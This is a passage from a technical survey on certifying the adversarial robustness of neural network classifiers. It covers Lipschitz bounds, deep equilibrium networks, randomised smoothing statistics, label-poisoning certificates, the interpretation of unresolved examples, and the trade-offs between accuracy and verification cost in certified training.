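If every layer has a norm of at most 1, L is at most 1 for the score vector and no norm has to be estimated after training. The certificate can then depend on convergence during training instead. One of the methods Brau and colleagues review adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when all the singular values equal 1. The classification loss competes with this penalty, so the singular values end up only close to 1. If twenty layers each have a norm of 1.01, the product is 1.22, and a certifier that assumed L = 1 would overstate every radius by 22%.

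Minimising the penalty alone with the right step size gives a well-known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal,

$$W\leftarrow W\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-W^\top W\big)\Big),$$

which turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. For s between 0 and √3 the result is never above 1. Starting from 0.5, for example, it goes to 0.69 and then 0.87. A layer computed with a few of these steps is therefore safe to certify with L = 1, even though it shrinks some directions unnecessarily.

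A method called SOC can also lose its guarantee through truncation. It builds convolutions from the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, which is exactly orthogonal, but it evaluates only the first terms of the infinite series. With only the first two terms, I + A, the norm is √(1 + a²), where a is the norm of A. This is above 1 for any nonzero A, so a certifier has to allow for the omitted terms.

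### Networks defined by a fixed point

A deep equilibrium network has no fixed number of layers. It applies one layer over and over until the hidden state z stops changing, and computes its scores from the state z\* that satisfies

$$z^*=f(x,z^*).$$

A robustness certificate for such a network must cover the converged states of all inputs in the ball. Bounds on an intermediate state prove nothing about them. Take a single neuron with

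$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9z+x),$$

and let the network answer B if the converged z is above 5 and A otherwise. At x = 1 the converged state is 10. For x between 0.9 and 1.1 it lies between 9 and 11, so the network answers B throughout and is robust.

Iterating from z = 0 with intervals gives [0.9, 1.1] after the first step, [1.71, 2.09] after the second and about [3.69, 4.50] after the fifth. These intervals all lie below 5, so a certifier that stopped at any of these steps would certify the answer A, which is wrong for every input in the ball. Waiting for the steps to become small doesn't prove the answer either, because the remaining distance to the fixed point is always nine times the last step here, and would be 999 times the last step with 0.999 in place of 0.9.

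Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, found a stopping rule which guarantees that the computed set contains every converged state. The method applies one step of the iteration to a set S of states, for all inputs in the ball at once, and can stop when the resulting set lies inside S. The exact iteration converges and, if started inside the resulting set, never leaves it, so its limit is in that set too.

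In the example, the interval starts as [0, 12]. One step gives [0.9, 11.9], which lies inside [0, 12], so all the converged states are between 0.9 and 11.9. This doesn't yet determine the class, but further steps tighten the interval while keeping all the converged states inside it. After eight steps in total, its lower limit passes 5 and B is certified. Once containment has been shown, stopping early can lose the certificate but can't make it invalid, as with dual bounds.

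The rule requires that the exact solver converge to a unique fixed point from any start. Monotone equilibrium networks restrict their weights so that suitable solvers meet this requirement. Müller and colleagues tested 100 images on one such MNIST network with 87 hidden neurons, at ε = 0.05, and 75 survived an attack. They found a containing set for all 100 images and certified 30, so the uncertified images that survived the attack lacked certificates either because the final sets were too loose or because the attack had missed a counterexample.

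The search for containment can fail. Müller and colleagues enlarge the set between steps, because a slightly loose set shrinks more easily than a tight one. Without the enlargement, they found containment for only 50 images and certified 9.

A variant with a simpler solver reported 26 certificates, but these have no formal guarantee because it found containment only at step sizes outside the range where that solver is known to converge. The networks may well be robust on all 26 images. Using a solver that converges at any step size for the containment check, and the simpler one only for tightening, gave the 30 valid certificates.

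The earlier method from *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) certified 24 of the same images and took about 600 seconds per image, compared with about 16 seconds for the later method.

These certificates apply to the exact fixed point, but a deployed network stops its solver at some tolerance. If the margin is very small, the approximate state may give a different class. Networks without the monotone restriction may also have several fixed points. For example, a neuron with z = tanh(2z) settles near 0.96 from a positive start and near −0.96 from a negative one, so a certificate would have to specify which fixed point it covers.

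*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) follows one chosen fixed point as the input changes, with proven limits on the numerical error. The procedure returns either certified success or "inconclusive", and an inconclusive result doesn't indicate whether the problem is hard. Success certifies that the computed state is the intended one, but robustness over a ball would need a separate proof.

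### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies that the Shadow Attack also targeted, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the winning class. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At p = 0.9 the radius is 1.28σ.

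This is another Lipschitz certificate. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying network. The class can't lose its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls from its value at the input to zero, which gives R. Unlike with power iteration, L is known exactly here, but p is uncertain because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network.

The standard procedure, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), estimates p by sampling. It first classifies a small batch of noisy copies to pick a candidate class. Then it draws n new copies, counts how many are assigned to that class, and computes a lower limit p̲ on p that is valid with probability at least 1 − α. If p̲ is above 1/2, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲). Otherwise it abstains without certifying the example. The second batch has to be new because the chosen class's share of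 the first batch tends to overestimate p.

The sample size limits the radius even if every copy gets the same class. When the true probability is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ. The lower limit is the smallest p for which this is at least α, so

$$\underline p=\alpha^{1/n},\qquad R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

At the usual α = 0.001 the largest certified radii are:

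| Samples | All copies agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| No limit | No limit | 1.28σ |

A classifier that labels every input "cat" is robust at every radius, but 100,000 samples can certify it only up to 3.81σ, and certifying 5σ would take about 24 million. A missing certificate above the limit set by the sample count therefore gives no information about the network. When 90% of the noisy copies get the same label, sampling error reduces the certified radius only slightly after a few thousand samples, and only a different network or noise level would give a substantially larger radius.

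The failure probability α applies to each example separately. If someone certifies all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at α = 0.001, up to 50 of the lower limits can be expected to be wrong. A wrong limit doesn't always mean a false certificate, since the class may still hold over the whole ball. Dividing α by 50,000 keeps the chance of any wrong limit in the whole set to at most 0.1%. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.57σ.

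### How many samples an input needs

Using a fixed sample size wastes most of the computation on easy inputs. For a target radius of σ, p̲ must exceed Φ(1) ≈ 0.841. If all copies agree, 40 samples are enough, but about 350 are needed if 90% agree and about 17,000 if 85% agree. An input with a true agreement rate of 80% should never get this certificate, however many samples are drawn.

Sampling until the lower limit passes the threshold breaks the guarantee, because the 99.9% confidence holds for one count at a sample size chosen in advance. Each extra check is another chance for the limit to pass by luck. With ten checks, the failure probability can be as high as 1%. If the number of checks is unbounded, an input whose true share is exactly at the threshold will eventually pass with certainty.

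The simplest repair is to set the number of looks in advance and divide α among them. With ten looks at α = 0.0001 each, an input on which every copy agrees needs 54 samples instead of 40. Choosing the sample size per input can therefore save a lot of work while keeping the certificate valid.

Another way to speed up certification is to compute each vote faster, but this too can undermine the statistics. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024) applied smoothing to equilibrium networks. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who studied adversarial training.) Each vote needs its own fixed-point solve, and certifying one ImageNet image took up to 88 seconds. Noisy copies of an image resemble each other, so Gao, Hou and colleagues start each solve from the previous copy's final state, which takes far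 fewer steps.

The votes are then no longer independent. If the solver does nothing, every vote repeats the first, and 100,000 votes contain as much information as one. The correction re-solves a random subset of the copies from scratch and computes an upper limit on the share of votes for the winning class that the shortcut got wrong. It then removes that share from the count and splits α between the two estimates. The whole procedure is up to seven times as fast, with almost the same certified accuracy.

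The correction adds its own sampling limit on the radius. If the re-solved subset contains 1,000 votes for the winning class and re-solving confirms all of them, the upper limit on the share of wrong votes is still about 0.76%. The radius then can't exceed about 2.43σ, however many votes are collected without re-solving.

Ordinary smoothing doesn't require the equilibrium solver to converge. The theorem holds for any classifier, including one that always stops its solver after five steps, as long as each vote depends only on its own noisy copy. The certificate then covers the smoothed version of that five-step classifier.

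### Certificates against altered training labels

Convergence matters differently when an attacker changes the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a prediction stays the same if an attacker flips up to r training labels. Its exact certificates use the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, is equivalent to a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose training problem has no poor local optima.

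With strong enough regularisation, the solution of that training problem gives every training example the same weight, whatever the labels. In the two-class case, the prediction for a test input t is then just

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,Q_{ti}\Big),$$

where yᵢ is the label (±1) of training example i and Q_ti measures its similarity to t. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the best attack flips the largest supporting terms first. If the terms are 4, 3, 2 and 1, one flip reduces the total from 10 to 2 and a second makes it negative, so the certificate covers exactly one flip.

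The certificate describes the fully trained solution at infinite width. A network whose training stopped early may not have reached that solution. At a finite width w, the network's outputs differ from the support vector machine's by order (ln w)/√w with high probability, so the certificate becomes exact only as w goes to infinity.

Partition-based ensembles avoid both assumptions. They divide the training data into separate parts without using the labels, train one classifier on each part, and take a majority vote. One flipped label can change at most one vote. If the winner has 700 votes and the runner-up 200, an attacker needs at least 250 flips to produce a tie. The proof uses only the votes, so it holds however badly each classifier was trained, provided that retraining on the same part gives the same classifier.

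Treating each classifier as a black box weakens the certificate, because the proof must assume that a single flip always changes a vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace that assumption with an exact certificate for each part. In one CIFAR-10 setting, 10 parts withstood a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. But those 10 classifiers were infinitely wide networks, so the 219 figure again depends on the fully trained solution.

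## How to interpret an uncertified example

An example without a certificate is in one of three states. The network may misclassify the example itself. It may classify the example correctly, but an attack or a verifier has found an input within ε of it that the network misclassifies. Otherwise, the example is unresolved because nobody has found a certificate or a counterexample. In the first two states, the network is not robust at that example. The network may or may not be robust at an unresolved example, and further search could resolve it without any change to the network.

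This is easier to see with radii. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. Hardly anyone ever knows r(x) exactly, but the search gives two limits,

$$a(x)\ \le\ r(x)\ \le\ b(x),$$

where a(x) is the largest radius with a certificate so far and b(x) is the distance to the closest counterexample so far. At a given ε, the example has a certificate if ε is at most a(x) and a counterexample if ε is at least b(x). In between it is unresolved. If the network misclassifies x itself, b(x) is zero.

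### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check and stop as soon as one produces a certificate or a counterexample.

1. Run the network on the unperturbed example. If the answer is wrong, the example is its own counterexample at every radius, and no verifier can help. For a training example, this means that the network has not fitted it or that the label is wrong. A correct answer establishes nothing about the rest of the ball.

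2. Attack the example. A success proves that the network is not robust there at this ε. How much a failure means depends on where the counterexamples are. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used an exact verifier to measure the distance from MNIST digits to their nearest counterexamples, then ran PGD once on each digit. PGD was very successful when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. A failed attack is therefore better evidence against counterexamples close to the example than against those near the edge of the ball, which is where SoundnessBench plants its own.

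3. Tighten the bound. A positive lower bound on the margin is a certificate, but a negative one is not a counterexample. For Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certifies 0.62% of test images, CROWN-IBP 23.31% and a branch-and-bound verifier 64.41%. So IBP fails on more than 6,300 of the 10,000 images even though the network is provably robust at them.

4. Split the problem. For a ReLU network, a finished search always ends in a certificate or a counterexample. An unfinished one establishes only its current bound. A second verifier may add little if it works the same way: Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound verifiers at 2/255, and they disagreed on 15 images out of 10,000. A different kind of verifier can add more. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier ran out of time on about 1,645 digits, and an earlier semidefinite method had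 certificates for 372 of them.

5. Extend the time limit. A longer limit lets a complete verifier settle more examples, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, but the software matters too. On another MNIST network, with the same formulation, their verifier settled every digit with the commercial solver Gurobi, but left 0.52% unresolved with the free solver Cbc and 3.80% with GLPK. Another timeout shows that the problem is hard for that program on that machine, which says little about whether the network is robust.

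6. Reduce ε. Repeating the verification at different radii gives a(x). Wong and Kolter find the largest radius their bound can certify with five or six steps of Newton's method per example. This answers a different question, since a certificate at ε/2 leaves the example unresolved at ε. Nor is a(x) necessarily close to r(x). On small MNIST networks trained without any robustness method, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best radius from several fast verifiers could be less than half the true distance.

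Once a training example has a known counterexample, more verification cannot certify it, and the weights would have to change. If the balls around two training examples with different labels overlap, no choice of weights can certify both.

A better verifier or different weights might resolve an unresolved example. Changing the weights can help even if the network was already robust, because it can make the network easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the network with the 1,645 timeouts and set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. Timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23% of digits, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The new certificates apply only to the altered network.

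### How exact verification settled an early case

Wong and Kolter's 2018 MNIST classifier misclassified 1.80% of unperturbed test digits. At ε = 0.1, it misclassified 4.11% under a PGD attack, and 5.82% had no certificate. This left 171 of the 10,000 test digits unresolved, with neither a successful attack nor a certificate. An ordinarily trained network had no certificates at all, although it misclassified only 81.68% of the digits under PGD.

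Tjeng and colleagues then ran their exact verifier on the same robust network. It resolved every digit, taking about 3.5 seconds each, and found counterexamples for 438 and certified the other 9,562. The true error at ε = 0.1 is therefore 4.38%. Of the 171 previously unresolved digits, 27 had a counterexample that PGD had missed and 144 were robust.

They did the same for networks of this architecture trained at larger radii. The last column follows from the other three (all figures are percentages):

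| ε | Error under PGD | True error | No certificate from Wong and Kolter's bound | Robust share of the unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 | 58 |

At ε = 0.1, about five in six of the unresolved digits were robust. At ε = 0.4, assuming that all the unresolved digits were robust would have understated the true error by almost 10 percentage points, and assuming that all were vulnerable would have overstated it by 13.5. The shares of robust and vulnerable digits among the unresolved ones also depend on the attack and the bound, because a stronger attack would have resolved some of the vulnerable digits and a tighter bound would have resolved some of the robust ones. There is no reason to expect the same shares for other networks.

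### Six networks with a 1,000-second limit

Exact verification of every test image is still out of reach for larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, three with the seven-layer CNN-7 architecture and three with a wider version of it. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and stopped after 1,000 seconds per image. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. The table gives percentages of test images, and the last two columns are calculated from the others:

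| Data set and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified | Timeout | Counterexample | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 10.92 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 10.76 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 20.36 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 21.82 | 34.60 to 35.92 |
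| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 11.04 | 27.81 to 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 9.53 | 28.35 to 32.36 |

The counterexample column is the standard accuracy minus the shares of certificates and timeouts. This assumes that timeouts occur only on images the network classifies correctly, which is plausible because a misclassified image is its own counterexample. If some timeouts occurred on misclassified images, the counterexample shares would be higher and the upper limits on robust accuracy could be lowered. The ranges would still be valid, as long as the timeouts include every image the verifier left undecided.

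The standard CNN-7's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 5.76 points higher than the wide one's. But the wide network misclassifies fewer images and has slightly fewer counterexamples, so its deficit comes entirely from timeouts. If every image that timed out is robust, the wide network is ahead by 1.99 points. If the same share of those images is robust for both networks, the wide one is ahead when that share exceeds about 74%. On Wong and Kolter's early networks, the share of unresolved digits that were robust was sometimes above that figure and sometimes below it, so the certified accuracies don't show which of these two networks is more robust.

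The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, but the standard network leads at 8/255 and the wide network leads on TinyImageNet, whether all the timeouts are counted as robust or all as vulnerable. Either order would reverse only if a considerably larger share of the timeouts were robust for the trailing network than for the leading one.

There is a little evidence about whether images that time out are robust. For a VNN-COMP benchmark, the organisers drew ten images for each of six networks. Three of each ten had timed out in an earlier 1,000-second run of α,β-CROWN, so 18 of the 60 instances were timeouts. The published results do not mark these 18, but the order of the instances suggests which they are. If that reading is right, the competing tools found counterexamples for three of the 18 and certificates for none. Vibecheck needed between 2 and 9 seconds for each of the three. α,β-CROWN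 itself found two of them in under 30 seconds, with settings its developers had chosen for the competition. The earlier run had failed on those two images because it searched in the wrong way, and running it for longer might not have helped.

The other 15 stayed unresolved. In total, 21 of the 60 instances went unsolved, so they include some that α,β-CROWN had previously settled within 1,000 seconds. The competition limits each benchmark to six hours, an average of six minutes per instance, which probably explains most of these. An "unresolved" label should therefore always come with the verifier, its settings and the time limit.

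### Are some images hard for every network?

If different networks lack certificates for the same images, the reason may lie in the images. Mao and colleagues tested this with networks from six certified training methods. For each of 10,000 test images they counted how many of the six networks had a certificate, and compared the counts with what one would expect if the networks failed independently:

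| Data set and ε | No network certified | Expected | All six certified | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

The overlap persists across architectures. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a five-layer network trained with IBP left 771 digits uncertified and a seven-layer one left 620. The two sets shared 526 digits, compared with the 48 expected if they were independent. Mao and colleagues suggest that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training could use this by presenting examples in order of difficulty.

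Some images are clearly harder than others, but rejecting independence between the networks' failures shows little more than that. Ordinary classifiers would also fail a test of independence if they tended to misclassify the same blurred or unusual pictures. The six networks share an architecture and a verifier, and their training methods all build on IBP, so an image that all six fail on might be easy for a network trained in some other way.

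An image can also go uncertified because the network misclassifies it even without a perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP-trained network leaves only 1,323 correctly classified images uncertified. It must therefore misclassify most of the 5,206 images that no network certified (at least 3,883) without any perturbation.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, by contrast, the IBP network misclassifies 146 digits and leaves 50 unresolved, so at least 256 of the 452 digits are correctly classified but have a counterexample. A better verifier could not certify those digits for this network. In both cases, unfinished verification can explain only a small part of the overlap.

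The counts don't show why an image is hard. Its class might closely resemble another, as cats resemble dogs, or the image might be ambiguous even to people or have the wrong label. Breaking the counts down by class would test the first explanation, and 452 digits are few enough to check by hand for the other two.

The counts are also for test images. A network can adapt to each training image during training, so the counts don't imply that equally many training images must go uncertified. The clearest cases among training images are still the duplicates with conflicting labels that Yang and colleagues found.

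If a network learns the wrong label for a training image, the image may receive a valid certificate for the wrong class. A mislabelled image that the network doesn't fit counts as misclassified, even though the network's prediction may be right. It is therefore worth looking at a training image that remains uncertified, to check its label, before running hours of verification on it.

### What to do with an uncertified input

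A deployed system can check certificates only for the predicted class. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes the usual design, in which the system returns certified predictions and abstains from the rest, which go to a fallback such as a human operator or another system. The fallback usually costs more, and sometimes there is no prediction at all. Abstaining is less of a problem for a spam filter than for a car that has to detect obstacles in real time.

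If the standard CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 abstained whenever α,β-CROWN failed to certify its prediction within 1,000 seconds, it would withhold correct predictions for 17.50% of all images, or about a fifth of those it got right. The wide network would withhold 29% of its correct predictions, even though it is more accurate. A system that needs an answer within a second would have to abstain even more often.

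If a model abstains whenever it cannot certify an input at radius ε, no attack that starts from a correctly classified input and stays within ε can make it return a wrong label, although it can still make ordinary errors. Lorenz and colleagues warn that someone who tampers with the model's training can deliberately cause it to abstain, so the fallback must handle a sudden rise in demand.

A human reviewer can supply the right label for an image or notice that it is ambiguous, but cannot tell by looking whether the network is robust on it, so an unresolved example stays unresolved after review. Review still works well as a fallback for individual decisions and for finding bad labels in a training set. With the standard CNN-7, reviewers might have to look at up to 34% of inputs.

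A third option is to report the largest certified radius with each prediction instead of a yes or no. A fixed threshold of 2/255 doesn't distinguish an input certified at 1.9/255 from one with no certificate at any radius, since both fail. However, if attackers can still shift every pixel by 2/255, lowering the required radius until most inputs pass raises the reported coverage without adding protection against those attackers.

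Abstaining treats every unresolved input as if it were vulnerable. This is a sensible precaution, because wrongly trusting an input may be far worse than checking it. But it is a mistake to measure robustness this way, or to count unresolved inputs as robust because no attack has succeeded. At 2/255, counting them as vulnerable makes the standard CNN-7 look more robust than the wide one, while counting them as robust reverses the order. A fair comparison gives both limits on robustness, or uses more computation on the unresolved images.

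## Coverage, accuracy and computing cost

A classifier that labels every image a cat is robust at every radius but only 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained network is about 91% accurate but gets practically no certificates. Certified training produces networks between these extremes, and settings such as MTL-IBP's α and SABR's λ largely determine where they fall. Putting more weight on the interval loss usually tightens the bounds and lowers standard accuracy. Running the verifier for longer can raise a finished network's coverage without changing its accuracy.

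### Pareto fronts

When networks are compared on both standard and certified accuracy, there is usually no single best one. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a SABR network with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy dominates an MTL-IBP network with 81.54% and 62.82%. It does not dominate another MTL-IBP network with 79.10% and 64.61%, because that network's certified accuracy is half a point higher, although its standard accuracy is 2.86 points lower. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front.

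These networks come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched for whole fronts. They compared four training methods on one seven-layer architecture, CNN-7, with three runs of 100 trials for each method on each benchmark. Each trial trains one network with one choice of settings. A statistical model of the results so far then predicts both accuracies for untried settings, and the next trial uses the settings with the largest expected improvement to the front.

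The table gives the two ends of each front, as standard / certified accuracy in per cent:

| Data set and ε | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
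| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, SABR tends to do best on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. The difference is clear on TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by only 0.12 points. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below 0.5 points as noise because training with different random seeds produces variation of about that size.

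At 8/255, the four methods' best certified accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% with plain IBP in 2021. Later work has raised certified accuracy by 0.77 points and standard accuracy by more.

A front includes only the best networks found so far. The standard CNN-7 that Ladner and colleagues tested, with 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy, dominates everything in the table at 2/255. The search may have missed good networks partly because of how it scored them. Complete verification of 300 networks would take far too long, so the search scored them with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and α,β-CROWN verified only the networks on the resulting front. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the search scores and the α,β-CROWN results was only 0.33 across ten networks. The search also required a score of at least 40% at this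 radius. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, for which CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31% of images, would have passed only if CROWN's tighter bounds certified almost 17 percentage points more.

### How much of the progress was tuning

A new method looks better than it is if its inventors tune it carefully and compare it with an old method's published figures. Mao and colleagues retrained the older methods with the same care as the newer ones. Certified accuracies before and after, in per cent:

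| Data set and ε | IBP, published | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 93.62 | 93.90 | 0.52 → 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 19.82 | 26.09 | 27.73 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

The newer method loses most of its advantage at the large radii but keeps it at the small radii, so the newer losses do produce networks with more certificates there.

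Some of the improvement came from correcting the code. Mao and colleagues found that earlier implementations handled batch-normalisation statistics incorrectly, and that many published settings led to overfitting. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP reached 93.18% in the new code with its published settings and 93.80% after retuning. They caution that the effects of the new code and the retuning can't be fully separated, because the new code allows settings that the old code did not.

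Both studies chose settings by their results on the test images, which Kaulen and colleagues call common practice in the field, but this inflates the measured accuracy of the best network. Suppose 300 networks all have a true certified accuracy of 64%. Measured on 10,000 random images, each network's accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.48 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 300 measurements would be about 1.4 points too high. Real networks fail on many of the same images, so the bias is smaller, but it is still upward.

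To check the effect of tuning on test images, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and tuned on those instead. The Pareto fronts from test-set tuning dominated the new ones completely at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. Setting images aside may also have left fewer to train on, which could explain part of the gap.

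None of this invalidates a certificate. The bias affects only forecasts of how many new images will get one.

### What one more certificate costs

A network is trained once, but verification is run separately for each image. Mao and colleagues estimate that a SABR or MTL-IBP training step with M attack steps takes about M + 2 times as long as an ordinary one, while an IBP step takes twice as long. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours to train and 75 hours to verify on 10,000 test images. On TinyImageNet, training took 42 hours and verification took under an hour and a half. The TinyImageNet network misclassifies 64% of the images, which need no verification, and Kaulen and colleagues note that methods requiring little computation often certify most of the provably robust images on this benchmark.

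Verification on CIFAR-10 takes an average of 27 seconds per image. At that rate, verifying all 50,000 training images would take about 16 days on the same graphics card. Training images may be easier to verify, since the network was fitted to them.

An average hides how unevenly the work is spread. If one procedure takes time T₁ and produces C₁ certificates, and a more thorough one takes T₂ and produces C₂, each additional certificate costs

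$$\frac{T_2-T_1}{C_2-C_1}.$$

For the MTL-IBP network, CROWN-IBP certifies 2,331 of the 10,000 images and the complete verifier certifies 6,441, which is 4,110 more. The whole verification took about 270,000 seconds, nearly all of it in the complete verifier, or about 66 seconds per additional certificate. For the network trained with plain IBP, CROWN-IBP certifies 5,457 images and the complete verifier only 142 more. That verification took about 130,000 seconds, or about 15 minutes per additional certificate. Both averages include the time the complete verifier spent on images it failed to certify.

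### Where to set the time limit

The last certificates cost much more than the average one. Kaulen and colleagues compared a limit of 1,000 seconds per image with one of 100 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. (They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these hours give factors of 6.3 and 7.0.)

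The MTL-IBP total covers 100,000 runs, with 10,000 images for each of ten networks. A run that ends within 100 seconds takes the same time under both limits, so all of the 1,104 hours saved come from longer runs. Each longer run saves at most 900 seconds, so there were at least 4,415 of them. Each also uses 100 seconds of the remaining 208 hours, so there were at most 7,477. Between 4.4% and 7.5% of the runs therefore took up at least 84% of the total time under the longer limit.

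This gives a lower limit on the computing time needed for each late certificate. If all 7,477 runs had ended in a certificate, each would have taken 531 seconds beyond the first 100. The true figure is higher because some of those runs must have ended in a timeout or a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also used a much faster graphics card than Mao and colleagues, so the comparison with 66 seconds, if anything, understates the difference.

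The longer time limit took an extra 1,104 hours and raised certified accuracy, but it mostly left the same networks on the fronts. If two networks each gain two points, their order stays the same. On TinyImageNet, the fronts needed a 250-second limit to settle. Kaulen and colleagues advise anyone short of computing power to cut the time limit before the number of trials, since some fronts were still improving after 75 trials per run. The search for MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 took 237 hours, less than a quarter of the 1,104 hours saved by the shorter limit.

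The stability of the front does not show whether a particular image can be certified within a given limit. An image whose proof takes 600 seconds has a certificate under the longer limit but is unresolved under the shorter one. A short limit is not always enough for comparisons either. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the order of Ladner and colleagues' standard and wide networks at 2/255 depends on how many of their timeouts are robust. Kaulen and colleagues similarly warn that the 300-second limit in their own comparison of architectures may have favoured the smaller ones.

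They urge the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of continually raising time limits to obtain more certificates. That makes sense for comparing training methods and for any system that has to answer quickly. It is less convincing for someone investigating a handful of training examples, for whom an extra quarter of an hour each matters little.

### A separate radius for each example

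All these figures measure certification at the same ε for every image. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, let the radius vary during training. For each training example, their method, ACERT, finds the largest radius, up to a cap, at which IBP can certify the example on the current network, and computes the certified loss at that radius. A misclassified example gets radius zero and contributes only its ordinary loss.

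IBP's lower bound on the margin changes continuously with ε and never rises as ε grows, so a standard root-finding routine can locate the radius ε\* at which the bound reaches zero. When a weight θ changes, the radius changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\varepsilon^*}{d\theta}=-\,\frac{\partial\underline m/\partial\theta}{\partial\underline m/\partial\varepsilon}.$$

The denominator is negative, so any change that raises the bound at ε\* also enlarges the radius. With two classes, the certified loss at ε\* is exactly log 2 regardless of the radius, so a flat training loss would not mean that training has stalled.

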